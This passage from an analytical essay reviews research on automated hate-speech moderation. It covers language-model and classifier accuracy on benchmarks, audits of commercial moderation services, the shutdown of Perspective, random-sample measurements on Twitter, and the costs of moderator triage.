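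Instructions unrelated to the policy can also affect a model's verdicts. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), four language models classified hate speech while playing characters with each of 16 personality types. The verdicts varied with both the assigned personality and the model. On Davidson and colleagues' tweets, Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts differed substantially from one character to the next. These are small models, and nobody would moderate this way on purpose, but the result suggests that an incidental sentence in a prompt can have unintended effects.

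### Written rules against past decisions

Human moderators learn a policy partly from earlier cases, and a prompt can include these cases too. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya with written rules, with the five most similar past decisions, and with both.

PluRule tests models on pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, one of which broke a named rule of its community. A model must name the broken rule or answer "no rules broken". Always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%. Given the comment alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 55.0%. It named the right rule for 41% of the violating comments and correctly answered "no rules broken" for 69% of the others. With the best choice of surrounding context, it scored 57.7%. Communities differ in their rules and in how they enforce them, and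 the moderators' decisions, which the test treats as correct, may be inconsistent. Even so, a platform that relied on GPT-5.2 alone to enforce its rules would make many mistakes.

Jev scored 48.4% on the same test with written rules, and 53.6% when it also saw five past decisions from the same community. The gain was much larger on HateModerate, the test built around Facebook's 41 hate speech rules. Jev gave exactly the right answer for 29.4% of the texts with the written rules alone, and for 51.6% when it also saw five past decisions. It still scored 52.5% when Mazzoni and Failla removed the rules and replaced their names with meaningless codes, leaving only the past decisions. The examples apparently conveyed Facebook's policy at least as well as the written rules did.

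This method can bring back the leak that using a language model was supposed to avoid, because a search for the most similar past decision will find a near copy of the test post if there is one. Mazzoni and Failla removed exact duplicates, but HateModerate draws heavily on DynaHate, which contains sentences deliberately made by slightly editing existing ones. Paschalides and colleagues dropped 14.7% of DynaHate's training texts because they were variants of texts in the other splits. Near copies could raise or lower measured accuracy, since many of the edits were meant to reverse the label and would mislead a model that copied the label of the most similar post.

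Giving models examples of past decisions did not help all of them. On OLID, a dataset for identifying offensive tweets, the examples raised Jev's ROC AUC from 0.79 to 0.82 but lowered Laya's from 0.80 to 0.70. With examples, Laya flagged far more posts but was no better at distinguishing offensive posts from inoffensive ones.

Jev also gives a confidence score, which is useful for deciding which posts to send to moderators. When it had past decisions to consult, it was right on 86.7% of 3,689 Bluesky posts, 30% of which were unsafe. It was right on 94.3% of the posts where its confidence was at least 0.8, which made up 72% of the total. The other 28%, where it was right only about two times in three, could go to moderators. On the Reddit pairs, the same cut-off kept 41% of the answers, and only 68% of those were right, so a platform would have to test the cut-off on its own posts. Laya's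 confidence scores were of little use for this, because its confident answers on the Bluesky posts were slightly less accurate than its answers overall.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard to cover in a written policy, because the same sentence can be affectionate or hateful depending on who wrote it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts containing slurs for Black people, women or gay men. At least five members of the targeted community labelled each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the uses were reclaimed. The paper tested GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat, as well as Perspective and four systems built for moderation.

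The systems' agreement with the community was close to chance. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs, and for the slur against Black people it was negative for nearly every system. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation endpoint did better, after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

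Adding definitions to the prompt helped some systems and harmed others. ShieldGemma gained the most: one added sentence, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, raised its F1 on reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64. The sentence lowered ShieldGemma's scores for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more lenient but only slightly better at telling the two apart. For the other models, the definitions changed the written reasons more than the verdicts. These models used the prompt's vocabulary in their reasons whichever answer they gave.

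Several features of the test may make the systems look worse than they are. The annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the models' task, as Chance and Chang describe it, does not include that assumption. Llama Guard and WildGuard only report whether a text is harmful, and the researchers counted "harmful" as "derogatory", although a policy against all slurs would flag non-derogatory uses too. WildGuard was also designed for conversations with chatbots. The results for OpenAI's endpoint need particular care, because Chance and Chang describe it as returning scores but also report labels and written reasons from it. Even so, a platform that installed these systems would silence the same posts.

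### Seven systems and one sentence

Different systems also score the same text differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups from templates such as "All [group] are [insult]", some with a call to harm the group. Seven systems scored every sentence from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score for hateful sentences about two of the groups.

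| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The systems score texts on different scales, so a 0.5 from Perspective, which measures toxicity, doesn't mean the same thing as a 0.5 from GPT-4o. Their flags are easier to compare. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the data that Mistral's endpoint flags a text when its score is above about 0.63, and OpenAI's when its score is above about 0.40. One system's scores for two groups can also be compared, because they are on the same scale. For example, OpenAI's endpoint scored hate against Christians almost twice as high as hate against "woke people". OpenAI's published category covers hate based on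 religion and doesn't mention political views, so the system is probably working as intended. Much of the disagreement between systems likewise comes from their enforcing different policies.

The systems differed more on friendly sentences. Praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan scored above 0.99 with Mistral's endpoint and 0.03 with OpenAI's. Sentences that called a group "great people" but referred to it by a slur against Black people scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with Claude and between 0.02 and 0.14 with OpenAI's endpoint. Whether such sentences count as hateful depends on the moderation policy. Ordinary friendly sentences without slurs caused few false alarms, with average scores below 0.02 for most systems and around 0.1 for Mistral's endpoint and Perspective.

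The study shows that changing supplier changes the rules a platform applies in practice. It can't show how often two systems would disagree about a real feed, because people don't post sentences like its test items in bulk and all the models date from 2024. A platform could measure that before switching by running both systems on a sample of its own posts and reading the ones on which they differ.

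### Audits of commercial services

Many smaller sites buy moderation as a service and cannot see the model or its training data, or in some cases which version they are using. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five such services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. It tested for over-moderation (flagging harmless posts) and under-moderation (missing hateful ones). The table shows the results on two of the four datasets, in each of which half the texts are hateful or toxic. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit abuse in news-site comments, and ToxiGen contains machine-written prejudice that avoids slurs.

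| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: toxic missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% is doubtful. The same table in the audit gives its accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, which fits a miss rate of about 54% on a set that is half hateful. If the higher rate is correct, OpenAI's service missed about as much of the implicit hate as Amazon's did.

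Even the best figures overstate accuracy, because Hartmann and colleagues kept only the Civil Comments and ToxiGen texts on which all annotators agreed, excluding the hard cases. Perspective also had an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw produced that dataset's labels with much the same instructions it used for Perspective's training data.

Several services were much better at ranking texts than at flagging them. On ToxiGen, Perspective had a ROC AUC of 0.83 but missed three quarters of the hateful texts, because its usual cut-off was far too high for this kind of text. A site would have got more out of the service by using its scores to sort a queue for moderators than by acting on its flags.

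To see what the services react to, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the name of a minority with the name of the corresponding majority in nearly 35,000 sentences and compared the scores. Sentences scored on average 0.24 higher with "gay" than with the majority term, and 0.05 higher with the broader label "LGBTQ+". Names for Latin Americans often scored slightly lower than "white". The researchers also measured how much each word contributed to errors. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" made the services more likely to flag harmless texts, while words such as "lucky" and "health" made them more likely to miss hateful ones.

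Google's service was the extreme case. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Datasets like those described earlier are a likely source of such errors. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the audit's neutral names for a minority were labelled hateful, so a model trained on similar data would learn to associate those names with hate.

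Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the services' errors. Of the texts labelled harmless that OpenAI's service had flagged, they judged 10% to be hateful and were unsure about another 13%. Of the texts labelled hateful that it had missed, they judged 12% not to be hateful and were unsure about another 18%. The labels could therefore be wrong for up to 23% of its false alarms and 30% of its misses. Among the remaining errors, the most common false alarms included harmless descriptions of a group, quoted or reclaimed slurs, and replies to hate. The companies have had more than two years to change the services since then, so these figures may not describe the current versions.

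### Letting a language model write the labels

Because labelling is expensive, researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) did this in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, which repeats an earlier study of whether detectors can recognise hate speech written by language models. They compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with existing human labels on 7,838 machine-written texts, and the two agreed on 86.4%. When they disagreed, GPT-5-mini was usually stricter. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and 270 harmless that people had labelled hateful.

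Becker and colleagues then used GPT-5-mini's labels to score nine detectors on a new set of texts, and OpenAI's own moderation endpoint came first on every measure. TweetHate had been the best detector on the human labels. When the endpoint makes the same error as GPT-5-mini, its answer is scored as correct, and the researchers point out that the two come from the same company and may treat the same kinds of text as hateful.

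The study also shows that comparing F1 scores can easily mislead when the share of hate differs between tests. Becker and colleagues report that detectors do much worse on text by GPT-4 than on text by the older GPT-3.5. But in the original human-labelled set, most of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, while most of the GPT-4 texts were harmless.

| Model that wrote the texts | Share hateful | F1 on hate, OpenAI's endpoint | F1 on hate, flagging everything |
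|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 94 | 84 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 93 | 76 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 68 | 62 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 80 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 66 | 46 |
| OPT | 27% | 61 | 43 |

A program that flags every text would show much the same decline from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Newer models may also write hate that is harder to spot, but these scores can't establish that. The same caution applies to the finding that all detectors do worse on human-written posts. OpenAI's endpoint had an F1 of 52 on those posts, but flagging everything would score 39 if about a quarter of them are hateful, as in Paschalides and colleagues' version of the same data.

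Becker and colleagues chose the threshold for each detector that gave the best F1 on the test itself, which slightly inflates all their scores. These thresholds worked badly on texts about gay people. Of the 595 that Perspective flagged, only 87 were hateful. In one of the texts it wrongly flagged, the writer said that gay people are awesome and that they were glad to be gay. The thresholds from the original study didn't cause this problem, so a threshold that looks best on average can fail a particular group.

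### Search and false claims

None of these tests asked a model to judge false claims. The evidence on that comes from older work, such as Thibault and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, where web search helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Newer models search far better, but higher scores would not necessarily mean they check facts better. The claims in most misinformation datasets come from fact-checking sites, which publish their verdicts, so a model may find the verdict by searching or may have been trained on it.

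The formula for duplicate posts can roughly estimate the effect of this leak. Suppose a search finds a published verdict for 60% of the test claims, and the model gets 98% of those right, where it would have got 65% right on its own. Its overall accuracy rises by 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.65), or about 20 percentage points, although it hasn't checked those claims itself.

Looking up old verdicts is useful on a platform, where people repeat debunked claims for years. It doesn't help with new claims, on which the model's score returns to 65%. To measure how well a model judges new claims, researchers have to block fact-checking sites and limit the search to pages older than the claim. For a model without search, the claims must be newer than its training data. As with duplicates, previously checked claims and new claims need separate scores.

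### Perspective's closure

Until this year, most researchers who needed a toxicity score for a text got it from Perspective. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017, made it free and extended it to 18 languages. By 2021 it handled about 500 million requests a day. Newspapers used it to manage their comment sections, and in a press release Jigsaw quoted the publisher Cofina Media as having cut human moderation by 60%. Around the same time, according to OODA Loop, Jigsaw's engineers noticed bursts of requests. These came from AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, that were measuring the toxicity of their models' text.

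*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence by reviewing 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Only 83 mainly tested it as a classifier. Another 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter language models' training data, and 61 to grade language models' output. The remaining 18 criticised it.

The meaning of Perspective's toxicity score was loose from the start. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that was rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. Many researchers then used the score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 for incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective also scores languages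 inconsistently. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that it rates German text as more toxic, which is a problem because researchers have used it to compare countries. Hartmann and colleagues cite an insult that scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

Jigsaw also kept retraining Perspective without version numbers or a list of changes. Slurs and code words change, so some retraining was necessary, but the same text could get a different score a year later. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in a well-known ranking by toxicity. A team that compared its own scores from the newer Perspective with rivals' scores from an older paper could have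 reported progress that came only from the change in Perspective.

Using Perspective at several stages made its errors harder to see. If it wrongly flags harmless posts in African American English, a company that filters its training data with Perspective removes those posts, and its language model learns less of the dialect. If the company then evaluates the model with Perspective, the missing dialect lowers the toxicity score, which looks like an improvement. There may have been a similar circularity between GPT-5-mini's labels and OpenAI's endpoint.

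Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. The company says advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with switching to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to recompute a published Perspective score. To preserve some of the scores, Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive covering 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to use it to compare a new classifier with Perspective as it was in 2026, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored a text in 2019 or to score posts outside the archive. The archive holds only identifiers, not texts, so deleted tweets will affect it too.

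For a successor, Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements. Five are technical:

- every result names a fixed version of the model and data
- the makers state what the tool measures and where it stops being valid
- the tool can take account of who is speaking, to whom and in what conversation
- the score reflects how far people agree about a text
- the makers report accuracy for each language separately

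The other five concern control. The tool should be open and independent of the systems it evaluates, with public training data and annotation rules. Affected communities should help define toxicity, and outsiders should audit the tool continually. Several institutions should fund it, so that no single one can end it by leaving.

These demands follow fairly directly from what went wrong, but some of them conflict. A tool that considers the speaker and the conversation needs personal data about people who are often targets of abuse, and publishing details about annotators exposes the annotators too. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have neither built such a tool nor estimated its cost. They cite Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, as a precedent. They also ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines, which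 would help more with old results than any archive.

In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse, one person replied that customers already use a language model for triage, with instructions suited to each community. Another user complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for his forum and was told to try a newer version. Most sites will probably handle moderation this way rather than wait for a shared tool, and few will record which model and prompt produced each decision.

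OpenAI's endpoint is the closest replacement, since it is also free and returns scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI may change the model behind its single public name at any time. Anyone who uses the default runs that risk, but Becker and colleagues requested a dated version from September 2024, and other researchers can do the same for as long as OpenAI keeps that version running. OpenAI has already deprecated the endpoint's predecessor, which the original HateBench study tested.

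## Measurements on random samples of a platform's posts

Almost all the tests so far used posts that somebody had chosen, by searching for slurs, writing sentences for the test or balancing the classes. For a representative sample, researchers instead draw posts at random from everything that people posted, so the sample has the platform's own mix of a little hate, more swearing and a great deal of small talk. If a classifier has a precision of 10% on such a sample, a platform that ran it over all the posts the sample was drawn from would also get about 10%.

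Few teams build random samples, because annotators spend nearly all their time on harmless posts. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 30,000 random tweets by Nigerian users and found 49 hateful ones (0.16%), which works out to about 1,800 judgments per hateful tweet. They paid annotators $12 an hour, so if each person labelled 100 tweets an hour, finding each hateful tweet cost about $220. At that rate, a test set with 1,000 hateful tweets would cost more than $200,000.

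### Nigerian tweets

Tonneau and colleagues trained a range of language models on about 4,000 other Nigerian tweets, which they had found using keywords and a classifier. They tested the models on three sets: tweets held back from training, a pool of about 2,000 tweets that the models had scored highest (half of them hateful), and the random sample. Average precision was 74% on the held-back tweets, 82% on the pool and 21% on the random sample. The best models scored between 83% and 90% on the first two sets and 34% on the random sample.

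On the random sample, one model scored 22.5% after training on the Nigerian tweets and 0.6% after training on HateXplain, whose posts are in American English. The test tweets were the same for both versions, so the rarity of hate doesn't explain the difference. One reason is that a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you" contains a word spelled like an English slur for Jews, and the version trained on HateXplain gave tweets with that phrase very high hate scores.

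Even the best model had no threshold at which precision and recall both exceeded 50%, but it was more useful for triage. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, of which roughly 1,500 would be hateful at the measured prevalence. Moderators who read the 9,200 tweets with the highest scores would find 60% of the hateful ones, or about one in every ten tweets they read. To find 76%, they would have to read 92,000 tweets, and only about one in 350 of the additional tweets would be hateful. The 60% estimate is based on 49 hateful tweets in the sample, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

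### One day on Twitter

HateDay applies the same method to eight languages and to four countries where most people tweet in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. For each of the twelve, Tonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 tweets, excluding retweets, from one day of Twitter traffic in September 2022. Three annotators per language or country practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached an alpha of 0.7. All three then labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet received the majority label.

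On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India, so one sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. (For India the paper reports 430, although 1.7% of 20,000 is 340.) Offensive tweets were much more common than hateful ones, 2.5 times as common in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese.

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, and two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They compared results on a sample from all the published academic datasets for each language, the purpose-written cases of HateCheck, and the random tweets. Across all models, average precision was 40% on the academic datasets, 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table gives the figures for Perspective, which did best on the random tweets nearly everywhere. HateCheck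 did not cover Indonesian or Turkish, and the researchers did not use it for the countries.

| Language or country | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 52.9% or 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
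| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | – | 6.5% |
| India | 61.9% | – | 42.9% |
| Kenya | 31.6% | – | 9.1% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | – | 8.6% |
| United States | 52.9% or 58.9% | – | 12.3% |

(Two tables in the paper disagree about English, and the researchers used the English datasets for the United States as well.)

The ranking of classifiers also differed on the random tweets. An open Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on the academic datasets, far ahead of Perspective, but only 3.5% on the random tweets, where Perspective scored 11.1%. Leakage is a likely reason, because the academic test posts came from all the published datasets for a language, which probably include the ones the open classifiers were trained on.

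The two language models scored lower than Perspective in every language and country, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful, without defining "hateful", and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This score has only four possible values, so thousands of tweets tie, and average precision favors scores that rank tweets more finely.

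### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Average precision falls as hate speech becomes rarer, even if the classifier scores every kind of post exactly as before. The drop from 87.2% to 9.4% therefore doesn't by itself show that the classifier is worse at recognizing hate speech.

Take a classifier that sorts posts into three bands. It puts 50% of hateful posts in the top band, 30% in the middle and 20% at the bottom. For harmless posts, the shares are 1%, 9% and 90%. Among 10,000 posts, half of them hateful, the top band holds 2,500 hateful posts and 50 harmless ones, a precision of 98%. The top two bands together have a precision of 89%, and all three 50%. Weighting each precision by the recall that its band adds gives the average precision:

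- 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86

On a platform with a million posts, of which 0.5% are hateful, the top band still holds 2,500 hateful posts, but now 9,950 harmless ones. Its precision is 20%. For the top two bands the figure is 3.9%, and for all three 0.5%:

- 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.039 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.11

| Share of posts that are hateful | Average precision of the same classifier |
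|---|---|
| 50% | 86% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

The score can therefore drop from 86% to 11% with no change in the classifier. The HateCheck figure is especially misleading because 69% of the English cases are hateful, so ranking them at random would score about 69%.

For English, the difference in how common hate is seems to explain the whole gap in average precision between the academic datasets and the random tweets. In most of the twelve samples, the top-scored 10% of tweets contained between 70% and 90% of the hate. If the lower figure holds for English, where 0.4% of tweets are hateful, flagging that 10% catches 70% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags about 9.8% of harmless ones. Tonneau and colleagues report that 31% of posts in English academic datasets are hateful. At that prevalence, the same rates would give a precision of 76% and an average precision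 of at least 63%, provided that precision is no lower further up the list. Perspective's average precision on those datasets was between 53% and 59%. It therefore separated hateful posts from harmless ones less well there than in random tweets, probably because keyword searches return harmless posts that resemble hate and because the datasets define hate in different ways.

This doesn't make the classifiers more useful for moderation, since a platform faces the same low precision whatever its cause. As the example in the first section showed, precision improves substantially only if a classifier makes far fewer mistakes on harmless posts.

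### Mistakes at the top of the list

The share of hateful tweets doesn't explain why the same classifier does well in one language and badly in another with a similar share, or which harmless tweets it ranks highest. Tonneau and colleagues read the highest-scored tweets in each sample. On average, 32% of the top 50 were offensive but not hateful. In five of the twelve samples, including the English and American ones, the top 50 contained more offensive tweets than hateful ones. Confusing the two greatly lowers precision on random tweets, where offensive posts far outnumber hateful ones.

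Some neutral tweets also scored high. In one, the user asked whether a certain political scientist was the one who had called Ukrainians subhuman. In another, the user called emigration a catastrophe, and changing a few letters would make the tweet hostile to a group. Many others were replies with too little context to judge.

The hateful tweets that the classifiers ranked too low were disproportionately about politics and gender. Political hate made up 66% of the hate in the German sample but is much less common in academic datasets. The classifiers were also more likely to miss hateful tweets on which annotators had disagreed. Tonneau and colleagues found that average precision correlated strongly (0.76) with how closely the targets in a language's academic datasets match those in its random tweets. Having more labelled data did not help. English has about 590,000 labelled posts and French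 18,000, yet Perspective scored 10% on random English tweets and 38% on French ones.

The correlation is based on twelve data points and doesn't control for the prevalence of hate speech. Higher prevalence also raises average precision, and prevalence was highest in India, where Perspective did best. Some of the political hate that was "missed" is counted as hate because HateDay includes politics among its grounds for hate.

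### How much people would have to read

If classifiers can't be trusted to remove posts, moderators have to read what they flag. The share of all posts that moderators must read to reach a given recall is:

- share to read = recall × prevalence / precision

When 0.7% of tweets are hateful, a classifier with 80% recall and 5.6% precision flags 0.8 × 0.007 / 0.056 = 10% of all tweets. The best public classifiers perform about this well. Tonneau and colleagues found that moderators would have to read at least 10% of the day's tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate. In Turkish, reading 10% would catch only 40%. In most samples, reading 1% would catch between 20% and 40%.

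Ten per cent of a day's tweets was 19,300 for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. At 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, reading the 5.1 million English tweets once would take about 6,400 people every day. The Nigerian result suggests that a classifier trained for one country can do better, since the top 1% of tweets there contained 60% of the hate.

### The same day under Twitter's own rules

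The 2026 study of Twitter's enforcement by Tonneau and colleagues uses more tweets from the same day. For each of the same eight languages and four countries, they labelled 30,000 random tweets and another 15,000 chosen in proportion to their engagement (the likes, replies, retweets and quotes received within ten minutes of posting), for a total of 540,000. The random tweets represent what people posted, and the engagement-based ones come closer to what people saw.

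On average, 0.29% of the random tweets were hateful, less than half of HateDay's 0.7%. The main reason is that the annotators now defined hate speech by Twitter's hateful conduct policy, which covers characteristics such as race, religion, gender and sexual orientation but not politics.

| Random tweets from | Hateful in HateDay | Hateful under Twitter's policy |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% |
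| German | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% |

Leaving out political hate would by itself lower the German share from 1.0% to about 0.34%, most of the way to 0.25%. It can't fully explain the difference for India, where religious hate alone was 41% of the total in HateDay, or 0.7% of all tweets, more than all the hate found there under Twitter's policy. The checking probably mattered too. In the later study, the first author reviewed every tweet that even one annotator had called hateful and corrected the label where necessary. That makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that one person's reading of the policy shaped the count.

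Each number is correct for its own definition, and precision estimates based on them will differ by a factor of about two. At the lower figure, people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets that day in the eight languages. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in the order they appeared would see a hateful one every two days on average, more than one a day in French and about one every five days in Portuguese.

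### What Twitter removed

Five months later, the researchers checked which of the tweets were still online. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the eight language samples, 20.4% were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the 706. The data doesn't show whether Twitter or the author deleted the other 11.8%, so Twitter removed at most 20.4% after the first ten minutes.

Users also delete ordinary tweets, so it is better to compare harmful tweets with harmless ones of the same kind. After the researchers controlled for features such as language and whether the tweet was a reply, hateful tweets were between 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Explicitly violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, but the sample included only 60 of them, too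 few to detect a difference smaller than about 15 points.

Twitter might have removed the worst tweets in the ten minutes before the researchers collected them. To test this, they searched the full day for nine phrases that call for killing a group of people, such as "death to" followed by the group's name. They found 90 matches, so Twitter had not removed all such language. They read all 90 and found only five real calls for violence, so a filter for even phrases this extreme would have had a precision of about 6%.

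The low removal rate is weak evidence about the accuracy of Twitter's own classifiers, which nobody outside the company could test. A good classifier with a cautious threshold, or with too few moderators to review what it flags, could leave just as much hate online. The five months also included the change of ownership in October 2022. The researchers attribute most of what they saw to the earlier team, because it stayed in place for about a month afterward and the most obvious violent hate still wasn't removed.

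### Poor at deciding, good at ranking

The public classifiers did no better on the larger sample. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Perspective was again the best of the trained classifiers nearly everywhere. Its average precision ranged from 2% in Turkish, which it doesn't support, to 31% in French.

Average precision fell proportionally less than prevalence did. In German, the share of hateful tweets fell to a quarter of its HateDay level, but Perspective's average precision fell only from 19% to 12%. In English, the share halved while average precision stayed at about 10%. So once political insults no longer counted as hate, Perspective agreed with the labels better than it appears to from the raw scores.

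GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released three years after the tweets, caught most of the hateful tweets but flagged so many harmless ones that its precision was very low. Some of these false positives may come from the prompt, which counted "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group" as hate, whereas the annotators' policy was about incitement and direct attacks. The model answered only yes or no, so the researchers couldn't use it to rank tweets. Newer models, or GPT-5.1 prompted with the annotators' rules, might do better, but the researchers didn't test them.

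The trained classifiers scored about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%. Out of a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, moderators who read that 3.2% would read 32,000 tweets and find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22. That is about 16 times the rate in a random sample, but automatic removal at that threshold would take down about 21 harmless tweets for each hateful one.

### The simulated triage

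Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a moderation team that works through such a list. The simulation ranks tweets by how hateful and how popular they are:

- ranking score = hate score × log(1 + engagement)

Moderators read from the top until their time runs out. How far they get depends on the size of the team:

- tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

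The researchers assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators review every tweet, so each moderator adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day. They measured success as the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that went to tweets the moderators had reviewed, using engagement as a stand-in for exposure.

The calculation used the number of moderators per language that X reported to European regulators in late 2023, and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. That workforce would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with reported numbers. Exposure would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

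The researchers then estimated the cost of larger teams, using hourly wages from $4.53 for Arabic to $20 for English. The table gives the yearly cost in dollars or as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | Reviewing | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | Three reviewers, 100 tweets an hour | 1.3% | $20.7 million | 7.9% |
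| Prevent 80% of exposure | One reviewer, 200 tweets an hour | 0.2% | $3.4 million | 1.3% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | Three reviewers, 100 tweets an hour | 8.2% | $13.6 million | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | One reviewer, 200 tweets an hour | 1.4% | $2.3 million | 2.8% |

Preventing exposure to hateful tweets usually takes less work than finding them, because most of them reach few people. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement after ten minutes, and the most popular 11% accounted for 80% of all engagement. German is an exception in the table, perhaps because its sample contains few hateful tweets.

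Tonneau and colleagues compare these costs with the largest fines the law allows. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and the German law in force at the time allowed up to €50 million. The English and German costs are well below those limits. The cost for all eight languages is above the 6% limit in the EU's Digital Services Act and below Britain's 10%, though the latter difference could be due to chance. However, no single regulator covers all eight languages. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of the technical limits of detection.

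The simulation's assumptions make triage look better than it would be in practice. The ranking uses engagement from the first ten minutes, and the simulation then counts that same engagement as prevented. On a real platform, that engagement would already have happened, and moderators could only stop what came later, which early engagement predicts imperfectly. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, but the study's annotators, who were trained and had no queue to clear, agreed only moderately on the three labels (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50).

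The paper's cost estimate may be too high because platforms seldom have three people check one post, and their classifiers can use an account's history, which the public ones can't. It may be too low because it covers only wages, leaving out managers, training, offices and the harm to people who read abuse all day. The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound in one place and a conservative lower bound in another, and there are arguments for both.

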